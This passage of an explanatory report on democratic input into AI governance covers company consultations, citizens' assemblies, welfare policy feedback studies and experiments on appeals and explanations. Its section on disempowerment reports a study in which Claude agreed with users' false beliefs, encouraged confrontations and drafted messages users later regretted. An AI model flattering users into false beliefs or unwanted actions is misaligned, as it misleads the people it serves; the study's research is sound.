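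*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the exercise, starts from the view that developers should not be the only ones to decide how models behave. Even so, the organisers made many of the decisions. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because other people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in trials. The Collective Intelligence Project also removed statements that it considered irrelevant, infeasible or too concerned with product features, including one that would have restricted the use of AI by people with criminal records. Anthropic published these choices and the underlying data, so outsiders can at least dispute the choices.

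The results did not bind the company. Ovadya and colleagues report that one clause was later used to train a model that Anthropic deployed, which puts the exercise at L1 by their definitions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with input from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public.

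OpenAI began by funding outside experiments. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each consult at least 500 people, and stated that the results were not meant to be binding, "at least for now". Nearly 1,000 teams applied. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported.

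OpenAI later ran its own consultation, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts that the company had selected. Researchers compared the rankings with the judgments of an AI model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and after an internal review the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. This was also L1, although this time the company changed its rules.

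Meta's first full forum, on bullying in virtual reality, involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries, according to *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024). Meta thinks it was the largest deliberative exercise ever held. Three later forums dealt with AI. Participants discussed proposals in small groups and questioned experts, and organisers surveyed them before and after.

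| Forum | Participants | What they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, on chatbots | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Letting chatbots use past conversations and seem human, as long as users know |
| October 2024, on AI agents | About 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | Letting users actively choose what agents remember, and making agents report the tasks they complete |
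| November 2025, on AI agents, with five other companies | 503 in India and the United States | Using agents for low-risk tasks, and for medical or financial ones only with safeguards such as the user's final approval |

The 2023 figures come from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the 2024 figures from Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, and the 2025 figures from Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Meta did not have to follow the results of any of the forums. Broxmeyer, the company's governance director, wrote that the forums could inform its long-term approach and help it plan.

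The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that after the 2024 forum, Meta promised to publish more about how it used the results, and the lab planned calls to tell past participants what had happened. These steps would partly meet Bovens's first condition, since Meta would be giving an account of its conduct. But participants still could not impose consequences if they disliked that account.

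### The case for citizens' assemblies

Supporters of deliberation know that these exercises were weak and want stronger ones. They mainly argue that the public usually challenges a decision after someone else has framed it. A lawsuit can stop a company from breaking a rule, but it is hard to use one to find out what people want AI to do. Landemore notes that when more than 200 economists and AI researchers called for action on AI in July 2026, they addressed economists, policymakers and technology leaders, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

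Deliberation may also improve decisions. Landemore cites as evidence the lower bias of Anthropic's publicly guided model, though this result came from one experiment with a small model. Ovadya and colleagues argue that deliberative processes can work across borders and find common ground on divisive subjects, and that they would cost companies less than a loss of public trust or a forced reorganisation.

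Several proposals would make public involvement permanent. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions from drafts by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only models trained to follow one of the three.

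This would give the council real power without forcing any developer to comply, since a company could give up its federal contracts. But the council could not write a constitution, and experts from government and industry would compile its training materials. Its power would also be limited to how models behave, so a developer could satisfy the council completely and still decide alone when to release a model or how to use it internally.

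The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes a council of experts and members of the public. The council might hold a seat on a developer's board, where its findings could influence the company's most important choices. The proposal leaves open whether those findings would be binding.

In Landemore's larger plan, chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and draft a global constitution within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions with each other. Finally, local and national assemblies would consider it, with referendums held where possible, and a global assembly could approve, amend or replace it. No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners can cite against them.

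The first stage would reproduce the opacity that the plan is meant to help the public control. Nobody can fully explain how a model turns millions of answers into a draft, and the companies that own the models have an interest in what the draft says. Landemore acknowledges this and adds that chatbot users do not represent humanity. Landemore also cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 models, which found their values were often more extreme than the average in the 88 countries used for comparison.

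Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected those constitutions without discarding them. This history is accurate, but it also supports Cohen and Suzor, because women won the vote largely by organising against the people who had excluded them. An imperfect constitution therefore needs to leave room for that kind of challenge.

### Who sets the question

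The strongest evidence that companies control the agenda is the questions they have chosen to ask the public. All the AI consultations described above dealt with how models should behave towards users. OpenAI said it limited its grants to this subject because it could test different versions of a model's behaviour. That is a sensible reason for an experiment, but the limit excluded questions about whether to release a model, how to secure it and how to use it inside the company. An interview study of people who work in AI, cited by Cohen and Suzor, suggests the pattern is wider. It found that commercial labs tend to seek quick public input on narrow questions and seldom involve people in deciding what to build.

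The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, says that OpenAI's programme looks like market research. Meta's forums raise the same suspicion. After the 2024 forum, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. The increase gives Meta a reason to hold forums even if the company ignores the results, but it does not prove that the forum was biased, because an event can both inform people and win customers.

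Replacing the company with a public body does not necessarily help. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart observed a panel of 150 citizens that the European Commission convened in 2023 to discuss virtual worlds. The Commission asked what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so the panel had no opportunity to question whether Europe should develop them at all. Organisers showed a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. When participants questioned experts, an improvised theatre troupe gave comic answers alongside the real ones.

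Of the panel's 23 recommendations, only one mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel made policies that already favoured large technology companies appear to have public support. Their account of how the organisers framed the discussion is detailed and persuasive. It is harder to tell whether the framing changed the outcome, because there was no comparison panel that heard more criticism.

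They also report an objection by the philosopher Cristina Lafont that would apply even to a well-run assembly. She argues that an assembly gives power to a few randomly selected people, and everyone else is expected to defer to them. A citizen who disagrees with the result had no part in reaching it and cannot vote the members out.

Defenders can reasonably reply that outsiders can help balance the information participants receive. Academics and groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the briefing materials for the 2025 forum, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. A company can also commit in advance to accept the result. Ovadya and colleagues want companies to move up their scale, but warn against doing so before the process is sound, because a company could bind itself to a bad decision by poorly informed people.

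Taiwan offers a more encouraging example. In 2024, when fraudsters were using deepfakes to advertise fake investments, the government invited people by text-message lottery and brought 447 of them together online. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. Support for making platforms reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after participants considered the drawbacks. The government put the group's concerns into an anti-fraud law within months, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026).

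Unlike the company forums, the Taiwanese panel had an organiser that could change the law, and platforms had to obey the result. But the government still chose the question, and the participants could not have forced it to act.

Meta created its Oversight Board in 2020 to review the company's decisions about content. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Stanger draws the broader lesson that a company that creates its own overseer decides what the overseer may review, and therefore wants civil society to found the institutions that govern AI, starting with public libraries.

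### Whether organised groups can capture challenge too

Open procedures favour people who have the time, money and skill to use them. Cohen and Suzor cite Yu-Shan Tseng's study of two online platforms for public participation, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan. It found that well-connected citizens exploited the rules and mobilised their networks, so the same people kept exerting influence. Companies also listen more to groups that bring in a lot of revenue. In the OpenAI crisis, the challengers won because they could withdraw their labour or their money, so their success is weak evidence that they were right.

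Cohen and Suzor reply that the danger is hidden coordination. Groups will form whether or not a procedure recognises them, and a procedure designed only for individuals makes it harder to tell that a hundred separate complaints came from one organisation. If groups have to act openly, others can question their motives and organise against them. This argument is convincing but incomplete, because openness does not make the groups equal, and a trade association can declare its interest and still outspend everyone else.

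Random selection offers some protection, because nobody can volunteer for a panel or pack it with supporters. The pressure may then shift to the organisers. Petit and Oleart report that Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the panel on virtual worlds, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the topic.

Frazier's plan combines the two approaches. An organised group could put a constitution before the council by collecting 100,000 signatures, but randomly selected citizens would decide whether to adopt it. Collecting the signatures would still be easier for a group with money.

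## Field studies of how institutions shape people's capacities

Several political theorists think people learn much of how to challenge institutions from the institutions they deal with. A parent on a nursery's council, for example, finds out how to raise a complaint, which other parents share it, and whether the staff will change anything. If a benefits office takes months to answer a parent's letter, the parent may decide not to write another. On this view, an institution that handles a challenge badly makes further challenges less likely.

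*The Public and Its Problems* (1927), by the philosopher John Dewey, set out an early version of the idea that institutions shape people's capacities. Dewey argued that people affected by actions they had no part in are a potential public, and that they become an actual one when they recognise the problem and act on it together. He thought that people develop their abilities by doing this, and that nobody is fully educated without a share in directing the groups they belong to. Carole Pateman similarly argued in 1970 that people who have a real say in one institution are more likely to take part in public life elsewhere.

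### Publics that last

The political scientist Henry Farrell doubts the usual assumption behind consultations, that people already have views and the organiser only needs to collect them. He argues in *There's a model for democratizing AI*, a post that draws on his colleague Hahrie Han's work, that most people don't know which AI policy would suit them because they can't tell how each would affect their lives. Unions, parties and campaign groups help their members work this out, and then bargain on their behalf.

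Farrell's example is the 2023 strike by the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. Film studios wanted permanent rights to AI likenesses of actors, including dead ones. An actor alone could only sign the contract or lose the job. The union worked out what its members needed and kept them on strike for months, though the studios had reportedly expected the better-paid members to break away. The settlement gave actors a chance to share in the profits from the technology. Farrell suspects that this did more to democratise AI than any number of OpenAI's grants for public consultation. The strike is a good example of a group building its own power, but the actors bargained with employers who use AI, not with the companies that develop it.

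Farrell and Han have since used this point to criticize citizens' assemblies, whose randomly selected members meet to answer a question and then disband. Members of a lasting group expect to need each other again, which gives them a reason to compromise and the losers of one argument a reason to stay for the next.

One of their cases is ISAIAH, an organising group in Minnesota whose members include 46 Islamic centres and community organisations, 500 childcare centres, churches and rural working-class groups. Its organisers meet for four hours every second Monday, and leaders from each part of the coalition meet monthly. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the group were furious, while much of the Muslim coalition and some rural members supported the ruling. The group talked it through and stayed together, and the next year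 it helped win a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

This account comes from Doran Schrantz, who directed the group at the time and had a strong incentive to credit its methods. Many other organisations backed the same laws. The case still shows that the meetings were meant to let people practise disagreeing over small things before they had to disagree over abortion.

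Farrell and Han concede that lasting groups can also do great harm. Germany had a dense network of clubs and associations in the 1920s, and the Nazis used it to gain power. Farrell and Han also accept that an assembly that met for years would build some of the same loyalty, so they object mainly to events that last a weekend.

### Ten years of argument about kidneys

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows a public that formed around the algorithm used to rank patients on the US kidney transplant waiting list. Far more Americans need a kidney than can get one. The algorithm weighs factors such as age and medical history, so changing the weights can decide which patients live.

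Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about a new formula for allocating donor kidneys, but they then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had their own ideas about what was fair. An early proposal relied heavily on how many extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant, which would have moved kidneys from older patients to younger ones. The system that took effect in December 2014 gives those expected extra years much less weight. It offers the best fifth of kidneys first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest with a transplant. It also counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps people who joined the list late.

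The process took a decade, far longer than anyone had expected. Robinson found that the debate changed which formulas participants considered acceptable, though it never reconciled their ideals. Some were unhappy with the result, but most could accept it. The patients seem to have become better at arguing about a technical subject because they were repeatedly brought together with the specialists.

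The study covers one process that ended in agreement, with no comparison case in which patients did not take part or the talks collapsed. The participants also had advantages that people challenging a frontier developer lack. They argued about a list of weighted factors, which a patient can follow without reading code, and everyone knew which national system they were trying to change. A ten-year debate would last many times longer than a single frontier model, though it might not outlast a standing rule, such as one on when a developer may release a model's weights.

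### What welfare offices teach

Researchers have tested the broader claim mainly on public programmes, in work on policy feedback, the idea that a policy changes how people behave politically and so affects later policy. *How do experiences with government programs shape political and civic engagement?*, from MPSA, an American association of political scientists, quotes Joe Soss, a political scientist central to this work. He observes that people learn more about government from the police station or the tax office, because they have been there themselves, than from the legislature.

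Soss argues in *Lessons of welfare* (1999) that clients treat a welfare agency as evidence of how government works in general. He interviewed people in two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) gave cash to poor families through caseworkers, who had considerable control over each family's benefits. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) applied more formal rules to people who could no longer work. AFDC clients who found their caseworkers arbitrary came to distrust government as a whole. Campbell, reviewing the field in *Policy Makes Mass Politics* (2012), reports Soss's finding that people on AFDC had less faith that government would respond to them.

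Interviews can show how people connect one experience with another, but Soss's sample was too small to show how common the pattern was. *From Policy to Polity* (Bruch, Ferree and Soss 2009) therefore used a large survey of 7,529 parents of young children in 20 large US cities. The paper was a working paper, and a sociology journal published the final version in 2010. Most of the parents were poor and many were unmarried. The survey asked whether they had voted in November 2000, taken part in a political group or demonstration, or joined in a civic group such as a church group, union or community organisation.

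The researchers compared three programmes for people on low incomes, each with a different relationship between clients and officials:

- Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which replaced AFDC in 1996, combines cash aid with time limits, work requirements and penalties. Caseworkers direct and supervise the clients.
- Head Start provides education and health services for young children, and invites their parents onto local councils that help run it.
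- Public housing works mostly through fixed rules, and tenants have little contact with officials.

Dewey and Pateman would expect Head Start to encourage participation and TANF to discourage it. Another school, led by the political scientist Lawrence Mead, expected TANF to encourage it. Mead argued that disorder in poor people's lives keeps them from acting as citizens, so a programme that directs them and enforces obligations should help bring them into public life.

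The table gives odds ratios from Bruch and colleagues, who compared people in each programme with otherwise similar people outside it. A figure below 1 means lower odds of taking part, and an asterisk marks a result that chance alone would rarely produce. The last two rows split TANF recipients by how strict their state's rules were.

| Programme | Voted | Any political activity, including voting | Civic group |
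|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 0.87* | 0.86* | 0.84* |
| Head Start | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.23* |
| Public housing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| TANF, stricter states | 0.78* | 0.77* | 0.69* |
| TANF, milder states | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

The effects are modest. An odds ratio of 0.87 corresponds to a drop in turnout from 50% to about 46 or 47%. That is still about two-thirds of the effect of a state making voter registration harder. Parents in Head Start were more likely to join civic groups, though not clearly more likely to vote. For parents in both TANF and Head Start, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

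The results go against Mead. People in the stricter TANF programmes took part less in everything the survey measured, while those in the milder programmes took part about as much as everyone else. The evidence for this difference is strongest for civic groups. For voting, the gap between stricter and milder states is small enough, given the margins of error, that it could be due to chance.

### Separating the programme from the people in it

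One objection is that people in different programmes differ before they join. A parent who signs a child up for Head Start may be the kind of person who joins things. Someone on TANF may be dealing with a violent partner or an addiction and have little time for elections. Mead thought the earlier findings might "reflect the people who enter programs rather than what the program does".

Soss's interviews give only indirect evidence that dealing with the agency changed clients' views of government. Clients described how it had, which makes the link plausible, but people can be wrong about where their opinions came from. A person who already distrusted officials might also remember a caseworker more harshly.

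Bruch and colleagues had three better ways to account for differences between the people in each programme. Their survey recorded criminal convictions, drug and alcohol problems and electricity cut-offs, which political surveys usually miss, so they could compare people with similar troubles. They also compared programmes that all serve the poor. Most usefully, they compared TANF recipients across states, which removes the difference between people who seek cash aid and people who seek a nursery place. Strict rules might still attract different people from lenient ones, but if strict rules put off the least determined applicants, the remaining recipients should be more politically active than average, and they were less active.

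That is a strong reply, though the researchers rightly don't say it settles the matter. Some problems remain. The survey recorded TANF receipt when each child was about one and about three, and some of those interviews took place well after the 2000 election, so for some parents the election may have come before they could have learned anything from the welfare office. Many respondents were couples or lived in the same cities, but the calculations treat their answers as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. When the researchers analysed all three programmes together, the link between TANF and voting fell just short of statistical significance, although the link with civic groups held.

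Plutzer (2010) avoided part of the selection problem by comparing states. The study used a national survey that followed young people from 1988 to 2000, and measured the share of eligible people in each state who received food stamps. Young citizens from poor families voted at very different rates depending on how inclusive their state's programme was. Because the study included everyone who grew up poor, it did not depend on who chose to apply. States that reach more eligible people probably differ in other ways too, such as how hard their parties work to win poor voters.

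Other programmes have had positive effects. Campbell describes how Social Security pensions turned older Americans from the least politically active age group into the most active. Pensions gave them money and free time, tied their welfare visibly to government, and gave interest groups a reason to recruit them. Only part of this effect is learning in Dewey's sense. Campbell's review also reports that researchers expected the 1996 welfare reform and a partial privatisation of Medicare, the health programme for older people, to change public attitudes, but found almost no change. Many people may not have noticed the reforms. People seem to learn little from a reform unless they feel it in their own dealings with the programme.

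The survey also cannot show whether Head Start parents learned on the councils that officials listen, or simply met other active parents who invited them to other activities. Bruch and colleagues prefer the first explanation because it matches the earlier interviews. The difference matters when designing a complaints procedure. If people learn from how officials treat them, a prompt and honest reply to each complaint would help, but if they learn from each other, letting people with the same complaint meet would matter more than the reply.

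### Skill and persistence after using a chatbot

Researchers who study chatbots can choose at random who gets one, whereas those in the welfare studies above had no control over who joined which programme. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, Americans recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

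This experiment had a selection problem too. The researchers dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with a chatbot could pass that test by copying, so the chatbot group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, everyone took a short screening test before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Skipping was 10% against 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger gaps in the first experiment are therefore probably overestimates.

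How people used the chatbot may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had a chatbot. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so some of the difference may reflect how willing they were to make an effort. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it afterwards, and a version that guided them instead of giving answers reduced the harm.

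*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a different result. Participants worked on a task with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about it unaided. Earlier use of the assistant did no detectable harm to their performance, and modestly helped people with less education. The results may conflict because Liu's participants had to solve new problems, whereas people in this experiment could remember what the assistant had told them about the same problem.

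There is fairly good evidence that copying answers from a chatbot leaves people less practised at the task, but much weaker evidence that chatbots make people give up. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants received the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it. Skipping a fractions problem is very different from abandoning an appeal over a benefit that pays the rent. Studies that follow people for months would provide better evidence of whether chatbots make people give up in cases like that.

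### Disempowerment in real conversations

A person may keep every skill and still act on a false belief, or send a letter that doesn't express what they think. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Their term is "situational disempowerment", and it covers three problems, each of which can be slight or serious:

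1. the person is mistaken about the facts
2. the person judges what is good or right in a way that doesn't reflect what they really care about
3. the person acts against their own values, or lets someone else do so for them.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might give them a false belief by telling them that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure them into thinking that the economy should come first, when they care more about the wildlife. Or they might know what they think but run out of time and send the planning authority a chatbot's draft that expresses a different view, so that they take part in the decision without having their own view heard.

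Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see clearly or to act on their values. They compare other losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. Losing the ability to solve Liu's fraction problems would mostly fall outside the definition.

A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger one rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user being in crisis or treating the chatbot as an authority.

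Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software.

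The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,000, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some of these users filed documents, ended relationships or confronted people they thought were conspirators, and most showed no regret. In about one in 5,500, a user regretted something they had done, typically sending a message that Claude wrote or coached them to write. The researchers think the true rates are higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot.

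Many of these users were very ready to challenge others, including employers, public bodies and neighbours, and Claude had encouraged them by agreeing that they were right. A complaint based on a false belief wastes the effort of the person who makes it and whoever answers it. It may also make officials quicker to dismiss the next complaint.

Some findings are less certain. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the data came from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. Claude's classifications agreed with human ones more than 95% of the time, but only when ratings one step apart counted as agreement, which is generous on a four-step scale. One category meant for users who submit to the chatbot also included users who made the chatbot call them "Master". The study also has no comparison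 group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have believed the same things, or sent the same message, after talking to a friend.

Users rated the affected conversations more favorably than usual, so a developer that trains its models to please people could make the problem worse without receiving complaints. Both lead authors were at Anthropic when the study came out. It is to Anthropic's credit that an unflattering study came out, but outsiders cannot check its figures because the conversations it relied on are private.

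### Using a model and dealing with its developer

The chatbot studies above all cover people using a model, not what people learn from dealing with the company behind it, such as when it closes their account or ignores a complaint. Using the model and dealing with the company could easily have opposite effects. For example, a chatbot might help someone write an excellent complaint that the company never answers.

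One guess based on the welfare studies is that a user who loses an account for an unstated reason, somewhat like an AFDC client with an unpredictable caseworker, might conclude that complaining is useless. But welfare clients depended on the agency for their income and met its staff repeatedly, while most chatbot users never contact the developer. Any lesson these users draw about complaining is therefore likely to be weaker. It may be stronger for people whose work depends on the model, such as a programmer who has built a business on it.

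It is also unclear how far such a lesson would spread. AFDC clients applied what they learned from one government office to government as a whole. Someone OpenAI treats badly might give up on AI companies, switch to Anthropic, or get angry enough to write to a state attorney general.

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether the way it handles account closures affects whether users later make complaints. It could give a randomly chosen group of users whose accounts it closes full reasons and a member of staff to argue with, and send the rest its standard notice. A year later, an outside researcher could ask both groups whether they had since complained to anyone about anything.

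## Experiments and records on explanations and appeals

Researchers have already run experiments similar to the one on closed accounts. They present people with an automated decision and randomly choose who gets an explanation, a human reviewer or a way to appeal. They nearly always invent the decision, and most measure how fair people think the process is, not whether people can get a bad decision changed. Records of real appeals provide part of the missing evidence, and some of the largest come from the European Union.

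### An appeal that could not succeed

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes an early, large online experiment on content moderation, the work of removing posts and suspending accounts that break a platform's rules. Participants faced an unfavourable decision, which some could appeal in one of several ways and others could not appeal. They then rated how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed, and how much control they felt they had. Discouragingly, none of the appeals improved these ratings.

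The participants had little reason to feel better, though. *AppealMod* (2023), a later study of appeals to volunteer moderators, notes that the experiment's cases were hypothetical and that nothing people wrote could change the outcome. The experiment suggests that an appeal people are bound to lose does not make a decision seem fairer, but it did not test appeals they might win.

### A rejected loan

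Appeals did better in an experiment about a bank. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, had 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank's algorithm had rejected. The researchers randomly varied four details, which made 24 versions of the story:

- The bank either gave no explanation, or told Kim how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led to approval.
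- The process was either fully automatic, or a bank employee stepped in when the algorithm's confidence was low.
- Kim could not appeal, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different human for a fresh decision.
- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Explanations made people rate the bank's information as fairer and accounted for 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other details left unexplained. The chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer and accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of the procedure, measured the same way. Both kinds of appeal worked about equally well. The employee who stepped in made no detectable difference, and the purpose of the loan did not change any of these results.

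Participants thought a bank with an appeals process had a better procedure, but they didn't think Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of how far Kim could express a view during the process was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome also stayed below zero.

The two experiments may have had different results because their participants did different things. Vaccaro's participants wrote appeals and still lost, while Yurrita's only read that a stranger could appeal. People may well think better of a right of appeal when they read about it than when they use it.

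Many people want a human to hear their appeal. In an online study, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023, *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*) found that this preference is stronger among people who want more control over their lives. They suggest that people expect to influence a human more easily than an algorithm. If they are right, the preference is not evidence that humans review decisions more accurately.

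Human reviewers may also be looking for the wrong mistakes. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyses written submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions. Most of the submissions recommended familiar methods such as complaints procedures and ombudsmen, and few discussed whether methods designed to catch human errors would suit an algorithm. A bank employee could easily spot a missing digit in Kim's income, but would struggle to tell from Kim's file alone that the algorithm gave too much weight to age.

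### Job seekers choose between hiring systems

Most of these studies hold the algorithm's accuracy fixed, so they cannot show whether people want an appeal to correct mistakes or for some other reason. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied accuracy as well as safeguards. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of AI hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%) and which safeguards they offered.

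| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
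| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value people placed on an appeal differed by less than 3 points between the best and worst error rates, even allowing for the margin of error. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them most in the systems that made the most mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value an appeal partly for its own sake, as a sign of respect. They cite a 1990 study of human decisions in which people thought a process fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when they spoke too late to change the decision.

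They also give a less encouraging explanation, which their data cannot rule out. The descriptions said that an appeal was available but not how often appeals succeeded, so participants might reasonably have assumed that an employer who wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants would also run a useless appeals process.

Applicants valued a human decision-maker about as much as a large cut in errors, whereas the bank employee in Yurrita's experiment made no difference. Wang and colleagues think the results differ because the employee only supervised, while the humans in their own study made the decisions. Participants do not seem to have thought hard about which role would catch mistakes. If AI screens applications first, nobody looks at the ones it rejects, but a human can still see them if AI only makes suggestions. Yet people preferred having AI only make suggestions by just 3 points, and the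 gap did not grow as wrongful rejections rose.

How much it matters that a human is involved may also depend on the stage of the process. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Lyons's group in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who conducted it. By contrast, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) ran a study of automated policy enforcement with 223 people, varying who the decision-maker was, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the decision-maker's identity affected how capable and well-meaning people thought the decision-maker was.

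The job seekers chose between hypothetical systems whose safeguards took none of their time or effort. Real appeals take time, sometimes by design. *AppealMod* describes a process that makes users complete extra steps before a moderator sees their appeal, so that moderators have fewer to handle. People may also use a system without accepting it. In Wang's sample, 7.8% of people doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

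### Help from a language model

Language models can give people a reason to complain, but they can also help people make a complaint. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), someone who reports illegal content to a platform has to explain why it is illegal, which is difficult without legal training. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could help. In the study, 450 people in Germany saw a mock social media feed with 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law. They had to choose the right legal provision and write down their reasons.

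A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one provision that the AI recommended, with a short justification. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with no recommendation. For everyone who had help, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision, even though those arguments also favoured the wrong answer, compared with 46% of people who saw a single recommendation. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 87%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both sides took a little longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204. The results resemble those of the fractions experiments, in which people who asked a chatbot for hints later did better than those who asked for answers.

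Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote. Two trained raters graded them for legal content and depth of reasoning and found no reliable difference between the three groups. The AI could help people choose the right box on a form, but it did not help them argue their case. This matters because a reviewer who doubts a complaint will want to read the argument.

Unlike the other experiments, this one measured whether people got something right, but it could not show whether a platform would have acted on their reports.

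### Millions of appeals in Europe

The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU a right to challenge a platform's decision about a post or an account. Most people who use this right complain to the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users had contested 165 million, so they won about 30% of the time.

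Users can also take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified to settle it. There are now eleven such bodies. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*. Stieffatre reports for the news service Agence Europe that in the first half of 2025 these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions.

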